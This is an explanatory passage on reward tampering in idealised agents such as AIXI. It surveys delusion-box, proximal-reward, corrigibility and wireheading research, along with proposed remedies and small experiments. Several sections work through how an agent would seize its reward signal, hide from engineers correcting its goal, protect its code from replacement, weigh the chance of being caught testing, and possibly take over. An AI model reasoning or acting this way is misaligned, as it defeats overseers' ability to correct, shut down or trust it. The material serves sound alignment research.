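Consider an agent like AIXI that seeks rewards between 0 and 1, and let $r$ be the reward it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the worst case for using the box with the best case for ignoring it:

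- If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and might get nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is at least $P$.
- If the agent ignores the box, it gets $r$ when the box exists and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is at most $Pr + (1-P)$.

The agent will therefore use the box if

$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{which means}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns nothing, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when $r$ = 0.5 and to 0.91 when $r$ = 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

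These figures are upper limits, and the agent may start much earlier. Suppose sending a program to a nonexistent box does no harm, so the agent can try it while working as usual. With $r$ = 0.5 in either case and $P$ = 0.1, its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is more than 0.5. Under these conditions, any $P$ above zero makes the attempt worthwhile.

The name "delusion box" is a little misleading for this agent, because the agent need not be deluded. It can change only the reward and leave the camera image alone, so that it still sees the dirty room. It knows how it set the box, and it correctly predicts that the next reward will be 1.

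### Why only the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

Rewards are not essential to the problem. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box | Does it still see the inner environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward number | Sets the reward to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, as soon as possible | Shows itself those observations | No |
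| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself an easy sequence | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use | Yes |

For the goal-seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose its goal is to fetch a cup, which takes ten steps, but three images would be enough to show it a cup in its hand. Actually fetching the cup is worth $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. The box is worth at least $P$/8, so the agent uses it if $P$ exceeds 1/128.

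The prediction-seeker first has to learn that there is a box. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining environments, so the less initial weight a hypothesis has, the more mistakes the agent may make before accepting it. If environments with a box hold 1/1,024 of the initial weight, about ten mistakes should be enough. Learning the exact environment, whose weight might be $2^{-1000}$, could take about a thousand mistakes. After the first ten, the agent can make the box print only zeros and never make another wrong prediction.

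The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many environments as it can by some distant step. Suppose eight are left, all equally likely and all containing a box. If the agent tells the box to print zeros, it will see zeros in all eight, so it rules out none of them. The same is true of anything else it tells the box to print, because it already knows what it will see. Observations from the inner environment might reduce the eight to four, then two, then one.

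Ring and Orseau make this argument for a knowledge-seeker that already knows how its environment works. They expect similar behavior from one that has to learn this, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That conclusion doesn't follow from the agent's resistance to the delusion box, because the agent seeks knowledge and places no value on people. It also counts every possible environment it rules out as progress, so a long series of coin flips could be as valuable to it as a medical discovery.

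### Why a reward-seeker may come to care only about survival

So far, the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent now "dies" when other code replaces its own.

For comparison, a survival agent earns 1 for each step in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a special case, the only two possible programs are the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The original agent can alter its reward without losing any information about the world.

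If the original agent knows its environment, it keeps the reward at 1 while it is running. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. A plan that keeps the original code running for 60 of the next 100 steps is therefore worth 60 to both the reward-seeker and the survival agent. Since every plan has the same value for both, they make the same choices.

Once the box reports 1 at every step, the reward-seeker compares plans only by their risk of ending that reward. Suppose a factory robot has two plans for the next 100 steps. The first produces 1,000 chairs but carries a 2 per cent risk that engineers replace the robot's code at the start. The second produces no chairs and carries a 1 per cent risk. The plans' expected rewards are 98 and 99, so the robot chooses the second and makes no chairs.

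The other agents have their own reasons to protect their code:

- The goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate.
- The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma. It needs to watch the world to notice threats, but watching leads to wrong predictions.
- The knowledge-seeker needs its intelligence to keep learning. Survival alone is not enough for it, since it must also keep finding things it did not expect.

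The survival agent may also be too cautious. If an action deletes its code for one step and then restores it, the agent may eventually stop trying that action for good. It would then never find out if the action later became harmless.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, and the equivalence depends heavily on the replacement program being the simpleton. If that program also kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being replaced and have no reason to resist. It protects its code only as a means to future reward. For agents that still have to learn about their environment, Ring and Orseau say only that it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour.

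The result also doesn't apply directly to AIXI. Ring and Orseau changed the formula so that the value of a future depends on what the agent's code in that future would do. AIXI's formula ignores changes to its code, so AIXI would defend its machine only if the programs it considers predict lower rewards after the damage, as Cable does for a crushed camera.

The modified agents represent their own code as part of the world and still seize the reward, so a better self-model doesn't remove the motive for tampering. Bensinger similarly concedes in *Solomonoff Cartesianism* that some non-Cartesian agents seize their reward. He adds that some Cartesian agents would not, including those whose goals concern patterns in the modelled environment instead of the input.

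### Is the reward the score, or what the camera sees?

Ring and Orseau start with an agent that already suspects it can control its inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne explain how ordinary learning could lead an agent to suspect this. Cohen goes through the argument in an interview on Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

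The argument begins by giving the designers something they could never have in practice: a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent looks for a model that explains its past rewards, and finds at least two:

- **The distal model:** the reward is the number on the box.
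- **The proximal model:** the reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models explain every past reward equally well. More data of the same kind can't change their relative odds, so the agent's preference depends only on the weight it gave each model at the start. The designers want the agent to believe the distal model, because the agent would then try to improve the world.

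But the agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The computer gets the number from the camera, so the reward is 1, and the distal model, which the designers wanted, is false.

Bensinger described a similar test. AIXItl might learn that the state of its reward circuit predicts its rewards just as well as the state of its reward sensor. Once it tests a case where the two differ, it finds that the circuit is the better predictor, and that tampering with the circuit raises its rewards more reliably than any work in the outside world.

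The number on the magic box is always right, so the designers can't solve this problem by measuring success more accurately. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would be enough. But every reward has to reach the agent through a physical process that the agent might interfere with.

### How much is the test worth?

Suppose that 100 steps remain, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent considers the two models equally likely. If it spends one step testing them, it loses at most 0.6. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then collect 1 instead of 0.6 in each of the other 99 steps, and gain 99 × 0.4 = 39.6. The agent gives this a probability of one half, so its expected gain is 19.8, far more than the possible loss.

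The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely. The break-even probability for that model is 0.6/39.6, or about 1.5 per cent, which is odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the distal model. The agent therefore still runs the test if the distal program is 6 bits shorter (odds of 64 to 1), but not if it is 7 bits shorter (128 to 1). With a million steps left after the test, the agent would run it unless the distal program were at least 20 bits shorter.

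An agent that cares only about the near future has less reason to test. With two steps left after the test and even odds, the agent's expected gain is 0.4, which is less than the reward it gives up by testing. Cohen therefore regards agents with short horizons as an exception to the argument.

These figures also hold only if nobody intervenes. Suppose the engineers switch the agent off if they catch it testing, so that it gets no more reward. If it isn't caught, it can expect 79.2 over the other 99 steps, the average of 99 and 59.4. Honest work throughout would earn 60. The agent should then run the test only if its chance of being caught is below about 24 per cent. Cohen expects that a sufficiently clever agent would usually find a way to experiment with little expected loss of reward.

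### Which of the six assumptions are weakest?

Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent that has confirmed the proximal model would not stop at a piece of paper. People would object and switch it off. To collect the highest reward for a long time, it would have to prevent anyone from interfering, which could mean taking control of the world's resources. Their argument uses six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

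1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias in favour of the distal model.
4. Testing the models costs it little.
5. If it has a wide enough range of actions, there is probably some way for it to take over.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

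AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition. Its hypotheses include every program, and its formula accounts for how each new percept would change its later actions, so it values informative experiments. Other agents might not satisfy the second, such as Cohen's pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible.

The third assumption seems the weakest of the four that lead to tampering, because it depends on the agent's task. For a program that has only ever played chess, "I get a reward for winning" is a simple model. The alternative model, in which the program is on a planet where a computer simulates chess and sends a reward when a certain memory cell registers a win, takes far longer to describe. Cohen thinks a chess agent would never test it.

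He expects the difference to shrink for agents that work in the real world, since they have to model cameras and computers anyway. This is plausible, but by the calculation above, a difference of 20 bits would decide whether an agent with a million steps left runs the test, and nobody knows how to measure the difference for a realistic agent.

Designers might try to make the proximal model longer relative to the distal one. One of the interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. If the designers cancel those rewards by pressing a button, a slightly longer proximal model still fits all the data: "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". If each such exception added 5 bits to the proximal model and none to the distal one, four exceptions would reduce the proximal model's odds by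 a factor of about a million. Cohen would like someone to study whether this approach could work.

The fifth assumption is the weakest part of the step from tampering to catastrophe. An agent can cover a camera with a piece of paper, but even a very capable agent may be unable to take over the world. Cohen argues that the agent would always prefer more security, so it would build a defence against comets, for example, if that raised its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. Over a million steps, however, this improvement is worth only about 0.9 units of reward, and a plan on that scale could easily add more risk than it removes. Cohen himself says that an agent almost certain of its reward would become wary of unprecedented actions, such as taking its own computer apart.

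The agent has a stronger motive earlier, while people can still switch it off. If it expects a reward of 1 in each of 99 steps but sees an even chance that someone will stop it at once, its expected loss is 49.5, and it would accept considerable risk to avoid that. Even so, the argument that the agent would tamper with its reward is much stronger than the argument that it would successfully take over, because a takeover also depends on what the agent could achieve.

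### Does the agent have to want reward?

The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many training methods, reward only determines which behaviours become stronger, so the trained system may never represent the reward, let alone want it. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to dog breeding. Breeding from the best dog in each litter makes later generations better at the task, but no dog needs to know about the selection.

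Cohen replies with a thought experiment about an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points, then apply that in the remaining attempts. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should try to achieve. The agent could interfere with the physical source of that observation.

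The reply shows that such an agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that the evidence has to be the goal. A nurse who uses a thermometer to check for a fever gains nothing by cooling it to get a lower reading. An agent that treated its score this way would have a reason to protect the display, because tampering would destroy useful information. This doesn't settle whether designers can build an agent that does so.

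Unlike the nurse, AIXI is defined to maximise the reward number itself, so Turner's objection does not apply to it. Whether the objection applies to trained systems depends on what they have learned to pursue, which is an empirical question.

### When is tampering a mistake?

An agent can tamper because it understands its reward or because it misunderstands its body. The difference determines whether better knowledge would stop it:

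| What the agent does | The belief behind it | Is the belief true? | Effect of better knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the delusion box to report a reward of 1 | Its reward input will read 1 | Yes | It tampers more reliably |
| Covers the camera after testing the two models | Its reward depends on what the camera sees | Yes | It tampers more reliably |
| Never touches the camera | Its reward depends on the magic box directly | No | It may start to tamper |
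| Drills through its own processor to reach the reward memory | It will go on choosing actions and collecting rewards | No | It finds a safer way in |

In the first two cases, the agent is well informed when it tampers. It gets exactly the rewards it predicted, and only its designers are disappointed. Bensinger calls such agents "rational" wireheaders, to distinguish them from agents that seek stimulation because they lack self-control and lose sight of their other goals.

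In the third case, the agent behaves well because it falsely believes that its reward comes directly from the magic box, so learning more physics may make it less safe. Knowledge usually has the opposite effect, as with an AIXI that expects to survive an anvil and becomes safer once it learns more physics. Designers who rely on the false belief about reward are depending on the agent never finding a reason to test it.

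The fourth case combines reward tampering with the anvil problem. Suppose drilling through the processor takes one step, and AIXI expects a reward of 1 in each of the next 99 steps. If it fails to foresee the damage, it values this plan at 99, while doing its assigned task for the same 100 steps would earn 60. It therefore drills and the machine stops, so the agent receives no further reward and the task is left undone.

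Wyeth's training with harmless disturbances might prevent this, because the agent would learn that damage to the chip disrupts its actions. It would then have a reason to leave the chip alone and connect a battery to the reward wire instead. It would also learn that engineers with access to the chip can disrupt its actions, which would give it a reason to keep them away.

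## Can the goal be defined so that tampering does not pay?

AIXI's goal is to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives on its reward wire, so a robot with that goal succeeds if it seizes the wire and feeds itself high numbers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the only rational choice for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. If so, designers need to give the agent something else to maximise.

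Suppose the cleaning robot has one decision left. It can clean, which leaves the floor 60 per cent clean and earns a reward of 0.6. Or it can leave the floor filthy and set its reward register, the memory cell that holds its latest reward, to 1. It predicts both outcomes correctly. If it maximises reward, it will set the register, because 1 is more than 0.6.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) starts with how he judges whether his dogs are happy. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs as he pictures them there, not about what he currently sees. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

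His proposed agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the learned model, and $z$ is one possible course of events in that model. Suppose a spotless floor is worth 1 and a filthy one is worth 0. If the robot thinks the floor is spotless with probability 0.7 and filthy otherwise, the history is worth 0.7.

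If the robot's utility is the clean fraction of the modelled floor, cleaning is worth 0.6 and setting the register is worth 0, because setting it leaves the modelled floor filthy. The model may include the register, but the utility doesn't depend on it.

Such an agent can also have a reason to keep its observations accurate. In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit that takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to feed itself made-up observations, it loses track of the bit and averages only 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

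This reason depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe it. Using the box would then neither help nor harm the agent.

Hibbard supports the approach with two small examples but offers no proof for agents in general. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only supply a description, such as text or pictures of a clean floor, and a procedure that later matches it to something in the model. This relies on the strong assumption that the procedure will find a match. If it doesn't, the agent fails or keeps searching. The general utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter added to AIXI allow goals of this kind, but designers still have to write them.

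### Treating reward as evidence

A description of a clean floor is hard enough to write, and "make people happy" is much harder. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the reward signal but change its role. Their agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function, and treats each reward as evidence about what that function is. It values an action $a$ at

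$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\;\bar{u}(s,r), \quad\text{where}\quad \bar{u}(s,r) = \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s,r)$$

The $B$ terms are the agent's predicted probabilities that the action leads to state $s$ and that the register then reads $r$. The $C$ term is the probability of utility function $u$ after the agent has seen reward $r$ in state $s$, and $\bar{u}(s,r)$ is the average utility of $s$ under those probabilities.

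This formula alone does not stop the tampering. Suppose the robot considers two utility functions, which both value the cleaned floor at 0.6:

- **Tidy** values the filthy floor at 0 and has a probability of 0.9.
- **Untouched** values the filthy floor at 1, perhaps because the owner studies dust, and has a probability of 0.1.

If the robot sets the register to 1 and leaves the floor filthy, only Untouched is consistent with the reward. Its probability rises to 1, and the robot values the filthy floor at 1. The robot has manufactured evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always values actions exactly as a reward maximiser does. Once it has seen a reward $r$, it keeps only the utility functions that assign the state a value of $r$, so their average is also $r$.

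Their remedy is a restriction on actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state it could lead to, the rewards the agent predicts have the same probabilities as the rewards its candidate utility functions would give:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Cleaning passes the test because the robot is certain that the register will read 0.6, and its utility functions would also give 0.6 with certainty. Setting the register fails because the robot is certain that it will read 1, while its utility functions would give 1 with a probability of only 0.1.

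For actions that pass, the formula no longer includes the reward, and the value is the average utility of the state under the agent's present beliefs about $u$. The filthy floor is therefore worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The robot can still learn what its owner wants. If it leaves both the floor and the register alone, it expects a 0 with probability 0.9 and a 1 with probability 0.1, which matches its utility functions. It then learns which function is true from the number it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you should conclude that there is milk from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

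This design spares the designers from listing the actions that count as tampering, but they must make $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the reward is honest. In a small simulation, Everitt and Hutter derived $C$ from $B$ using two states they knew to be honest. The simulation had ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four ways of treating the reward. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the highest reported reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from.

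The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it misses a problem with later rewards. The robot could clean the floor and also freeze the register at 0.6. This passes the test, because both predictions are still 0.6, but the robot would learn nothing from any later reward. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't corrupt its rewards unless it has something to gain.

Everitt and Hutter also point to a troublesome candidate for the utility function: "a state is as good as the register says". It fits every reward the agent could see, tampered with or not. An exact test would still block tampering as long as some other candidate conflicted with it. But learned probabilities rarely match exactly, and they leave open how much error the result can tolerate. Suppose the engineers allow a difference of 0.1, and the troublesome candidate has a probability of 0.95. Setting the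 register then passes the test, and the robot values it at 1.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Often a program computes an agent's reward from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt this process. An agent tampers with the *reward function* if it changes the program, its output, or the feedback that people use to improve it. It tampers with the function's *input* if it leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The distinction is still used, for instance in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025).

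Setting the register to 1 overrides the program's output, so it belongs with tampering with the function. The remedy for this is a small change to what the agent adds up. A standard agent uses whichever version of the reward function will be running at each future time $t$. The alternative uses the version that is running now, at time $k$:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

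$S_t$ is the predicted state of the world, and $\Theta$ marks the version of the function. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this rule for a program that can rewrite all its own code.

Suppose the robot's current reward function returns the fraction of the floor that is clean. The robot predicts that cleaning would leave 60% of the floor clean, so cleaning scores 0.6. Tampering would make the reward machine output 1 for any floor, but the robot uses its current function to score this plan too. It predicts that the floor would be filthy, so tampering scores 0.

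| What the agent maximises | Clean the floor | Set the register to 1 | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it receives | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| The cleanliness of the modelled floor | 0.6 | 0 | The description of a clean floor matches the right thing in the model |
| An unknown utility function, with reward as evidence | 0.6 | Forbidden (the filthy floor is worth 0.1) | $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the reward is honest |
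| The state of the world, scored by today's reward function | 0.6 | 0 | Today's function receives true information about the floor |

### Will the agent let people correct its goal?

An agent that scores the future by its present goal may have reason to keep that goal even if the goal is wrong. Suppose a flaw in the robot's reward function gives it 0.9 per step for sweeping dirt under the rug and 0.6 for honest cleaning. Engineers are coming to fix the flaw, ten steps remain, and the robot can avoid them by giving up 0.5 reward.

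If the robot foresees that the repair would make it clean honestly, it scores the repaired future at 10 × 0.6 = 6. It scores avoiding the engineers at 10 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so it hides. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more generally that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goal as one more part of the environment to shape.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent that ignores this effect. It plans as if it will choose all later actions by its current reward function, even if that function changes. It therefore expects to sweep dirt under the rug for ten steps either way. It values letting the engineers in at 9 and avoiding them at 8.5, so it lets them in, and afterwards it cleans properly.

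AIXI already plans this way, so it assigns no value to a faster chip. If its designers replaced the reward with a function of the world, it would accept a correction to its goal for the same reason.

But an agent that doesn't resist corrections has no reason to prevent accidents either. If a power surge were about to scramble the reward function, the robot would not give up even 0.01 to stop it. For this reason, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had reached the stricter conclusion that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent both foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent protects its goal whether the goal is good or bad, so the disagreement is about whether accidental damage to a good goal is a greater danger than resistance to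 correcting a bad one.

An agent may become harder to correct even if its goal stays fixed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a change which improves an agent's expected performance can also weaken its ability to learn from later feedback. An agent that judges changes by its current goal could approve such a change, because it leaves the goal the same.

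Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but not steer them. The agent optimises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the engineers and waiting there. Dodging the engineers gains the agent nothing, because it doesn't change what they would have done if the agent had followed that policy. The agent may still have an incentive to learn more about what they would have done, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might interrogate people by force to find out.

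### What happens when the function reads a camera?

So far, the robot has applied its reward function directly to the floor. A real program would more likely apply it to a camera image. The present function, applied to the predicted image, returns 1 if the robot holds a photograph of a spotless floor in front of its lens and 0.6 if it cleans. Scoring the future by the present function therefore does not prevent the robot from tampering with its input.

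Everitt and colleagues address this problem by using Hibbard's idea and computing the reward from the agent's beliefs, which the photograph doesn't change. But the format of those beliefs may change as the agent learns. One version of the model might store "90 per cent sure that the floor is clean" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then give more reward for a filthy floor than a clean one, even though the robot's beliefs stayed accurate. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete.

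### A version that learns

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a learning system that evaluates changes to itself by its current goal. Ordinary systems of this type store their experiences and train on them. If an experience's reward differs from the system's prediction, this system checks the experience before storing it. It trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and estimates how well each would behave according to its current goal. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

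The new system was tested on four grid puzzles and three simulated robot tasks, each with a way to collect reward without doing the task. In one puzzle, the agent should push a box up, but a button gives a false bonus of 5. The ordinary learner pressed the button repeatedly and moved the box down. The new system kept pushing the box up, and in all seven tasks it did about as well as a system trained on the true reward.

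To do this, it needed some early experience without tampering. With none, it behaved like the ordinary learner in the box puzzle, but 300 training steps in a version without the button were enough in every run. The clean data may account for much of the success. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward estimates learned from clean data, the simpler system matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen estimates contained errors.

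The system is guaranteed to reject every experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, as long as its estimates of how good a behaviour really is are never off by more than $\varepsilon$. For the cleaning robot, switching from cleaning to tampering lowers the true value from 0.6 to 0, so the guarantee rules out this switch if errors stay below 0.3, but an evaluator that mistakes a photograph for a clean floor is off by 1.

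In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, stepping into a bucket made every tomato look watered. The system avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. In the box puzzle, it also succeeded with a model it had learned, but there the button changed only the reward, not what the system saw. The experiments therefore support having a system judge changes by its current goal, but they don't show that it can learn for itself which tomatoes are actually watered.

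### How errors about the body become errors about the goal

An agent that cares about the floor has to work out which part of its model represents the floor, whereas a reward maximiser receives its reward directly as input. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects future systems to learn models more complex than those in human minds, which would make it hard for designers to build in safeguards.

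Suppose the engineers specify the goal with a thousand labelled camera images. The robot's model contains both the condition of the floor and the picture that its camera sends to the chip. The two agreed in all thousand cases, so the labels fit both. If the matching procedure picks the picture, the robot will hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. This is the proximal model of reward again, but now it is part of the goal. Testing can't correct it, because the robot's predictions are already right. It knows that the floor is filthy, but its goal depends only on the picture.

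A robot could exclude its own eyes from the search if it knew which parts of its model represented them, but a Cartesian agent's model doesn't label those parts. To label them, the agent would need a bridge hypothesis, a rule that specifies which physical events in the model are its own experiences.

The agent's actions raise a similar problem. Hibbard's example utility functions compare something in the environment with the agent's action as the history records it. Suppose a robot scores 1 for sending the command "brake" whenever a child is in its path. If someone cuts the cable to the brakes, the robot still sends the command and scores 1. The engineers could define the goal by the motion of the modelled wheels instead, but they would have to notice that the robot can send the command without the wheels slowing.

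Even a robot with the right goal can destroy itself by accident. Suppose the cleaning robot can flood its own housing to reach the dirt underneath, and hasn't learned that water would stop its chip. It expects to go on cleaning afterwards and predicts a floor that is 70 per cent clean for the next 99 steps. The predicted total is 69.3, compared with 59.4 for cleaning as usual, so it floods the housing. The chip fails, and if the abandoned floor is on average 10 per cent clean, the true total is 9.9. The robot would make the same choice whether it scored the modelled floor, treated reward as evidence or used today's reward function, because the mistake is in its prediction.

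The existing proofs don't cover the flooded robot, because water reaches its program without passing through its action or observation channels. Hibbard shows that his agent would never choose to change its own utility function, but he assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that actions and observations have well-defined channels, and that the agent's reward function and model affect the world only through its actions.

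## Do systems built so far show either failure?

No system built so far performs universal induction, so the theorems about AIXI don't apply directly to any existing system. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training first adjusts the weights so the network predicts text well, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them to make outputs that earned reward more likely. The network doesn't compute AIXI's sum over programs, and its design includes no instruction to maximise reward.

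Two worries still apply. A capable system might alter the channel that carries reward to the learning process during training. And a system that plans could be wrong about what will happen once its hardware or weights are gone.

### Does training by reward make a system want reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that training a system with reward usually does not make it seek reward. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses to get reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. AIXI fits this definition. Turner doubts that trained systems will, at least under the policy-gradient methods he had in mind, which make an action more likely when reward follows it.

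Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing just before, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner questions whether it would then press the button itself, since thoughts about the button have never come before a reward and so training has never strengthened them. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and ignore trash. If it cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, much like an agent that scores the future by its present reward function.

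Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but sees no evidence that any real training method approaches AIXI as a limit.

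Turner's critics have a good reply to the point about selection: reward and task rarely coincide perfectly. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 programming exercises, and in 50 of them a faulty test rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one. A system that always writes the correct program is rewarded on 950 exercises, while one that works out what each test will accept is rewarded on all 1,000, so training favours the second. Training can therefore teach a system to aim at the test instead of the task. Overwriting its score is a further step, and training would reward that only if the system had chances to do it.

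Unlike the trash robot, language models have read about rewards, and about machines that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that this prior reading makes reward optimisers more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself.

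It also matters whether the system is still learning. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes systems that only act once their training has ended from systems that keep learning as they act. A language model with fixed weights may have no reward signal left to take control of, although it can still pursue whatever it learned to pursue in training.

Turner's argument shows that a system trained by reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Some training runs might still produce a system that does, and researchers have tried to find out by giving systems the opportunity to tamper with their reward.

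### What happens in small simulated worlds?

The oldest of these experiments used agents that were reward maximisers from the start. Majha and colleagues ran approximations of AIXI in square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. The agent knew the layout except for the location of a dispenser that gave a high reward with a fixed probability. It received a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall. Each grid also contained a blue tile that corrupted the reward process when the agent stepped on it.

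In one version, the tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, about $10^{16}$. In others, it replaced the reward function, the agent's percepts or the function that produced its observations. The agents tampered in every version, which confirms the prediction for agents that choose actions by calculating future reward over a long enough horizon. These experiments don't test Turner's claim, because the researchers programmed the agents to calculate future reward.

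Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used agents that had to learn by trial and error, with a policy-gradient method of the kind Turner discusses. In the main task, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. It also has three internal "needs", which grow over time and which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive is the sum of their squares:

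$$D_0 = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

At each step, the agent's reward equals the decrease in its drive, so an increase gives a negative reward. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so their total can never exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into a tamper button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75, but later presses only recover the reward lost since the previous press. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, ten steps raise the drive to about 0.012. The agent loses that much reward as the drive rises and regains it by pressing again.

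An agent gets much more reward by finishing the task. In a typical layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.98. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal was worth at least 1.46 in each, after discounting later rewards. An agent that didn't reach the goal could get at most 0.75.

When the button was available, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 per button press, they solved the main task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they succeeded in only 3 of 20.

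Metoyer calls this wireheading, and it is a form of reward tampering because the button alters the state from which the program computes the reward. But the agents were not reward optimisers, since they received less than half the reward available. They probably weren't seeking the button either. Their choices stayed close to random, and an agent choosing at random among seven actions would press it about 91 times in 640 steps. The experiment is better evidence that a tamperable signal can prevent learning than that a system will learn to tamper with it.

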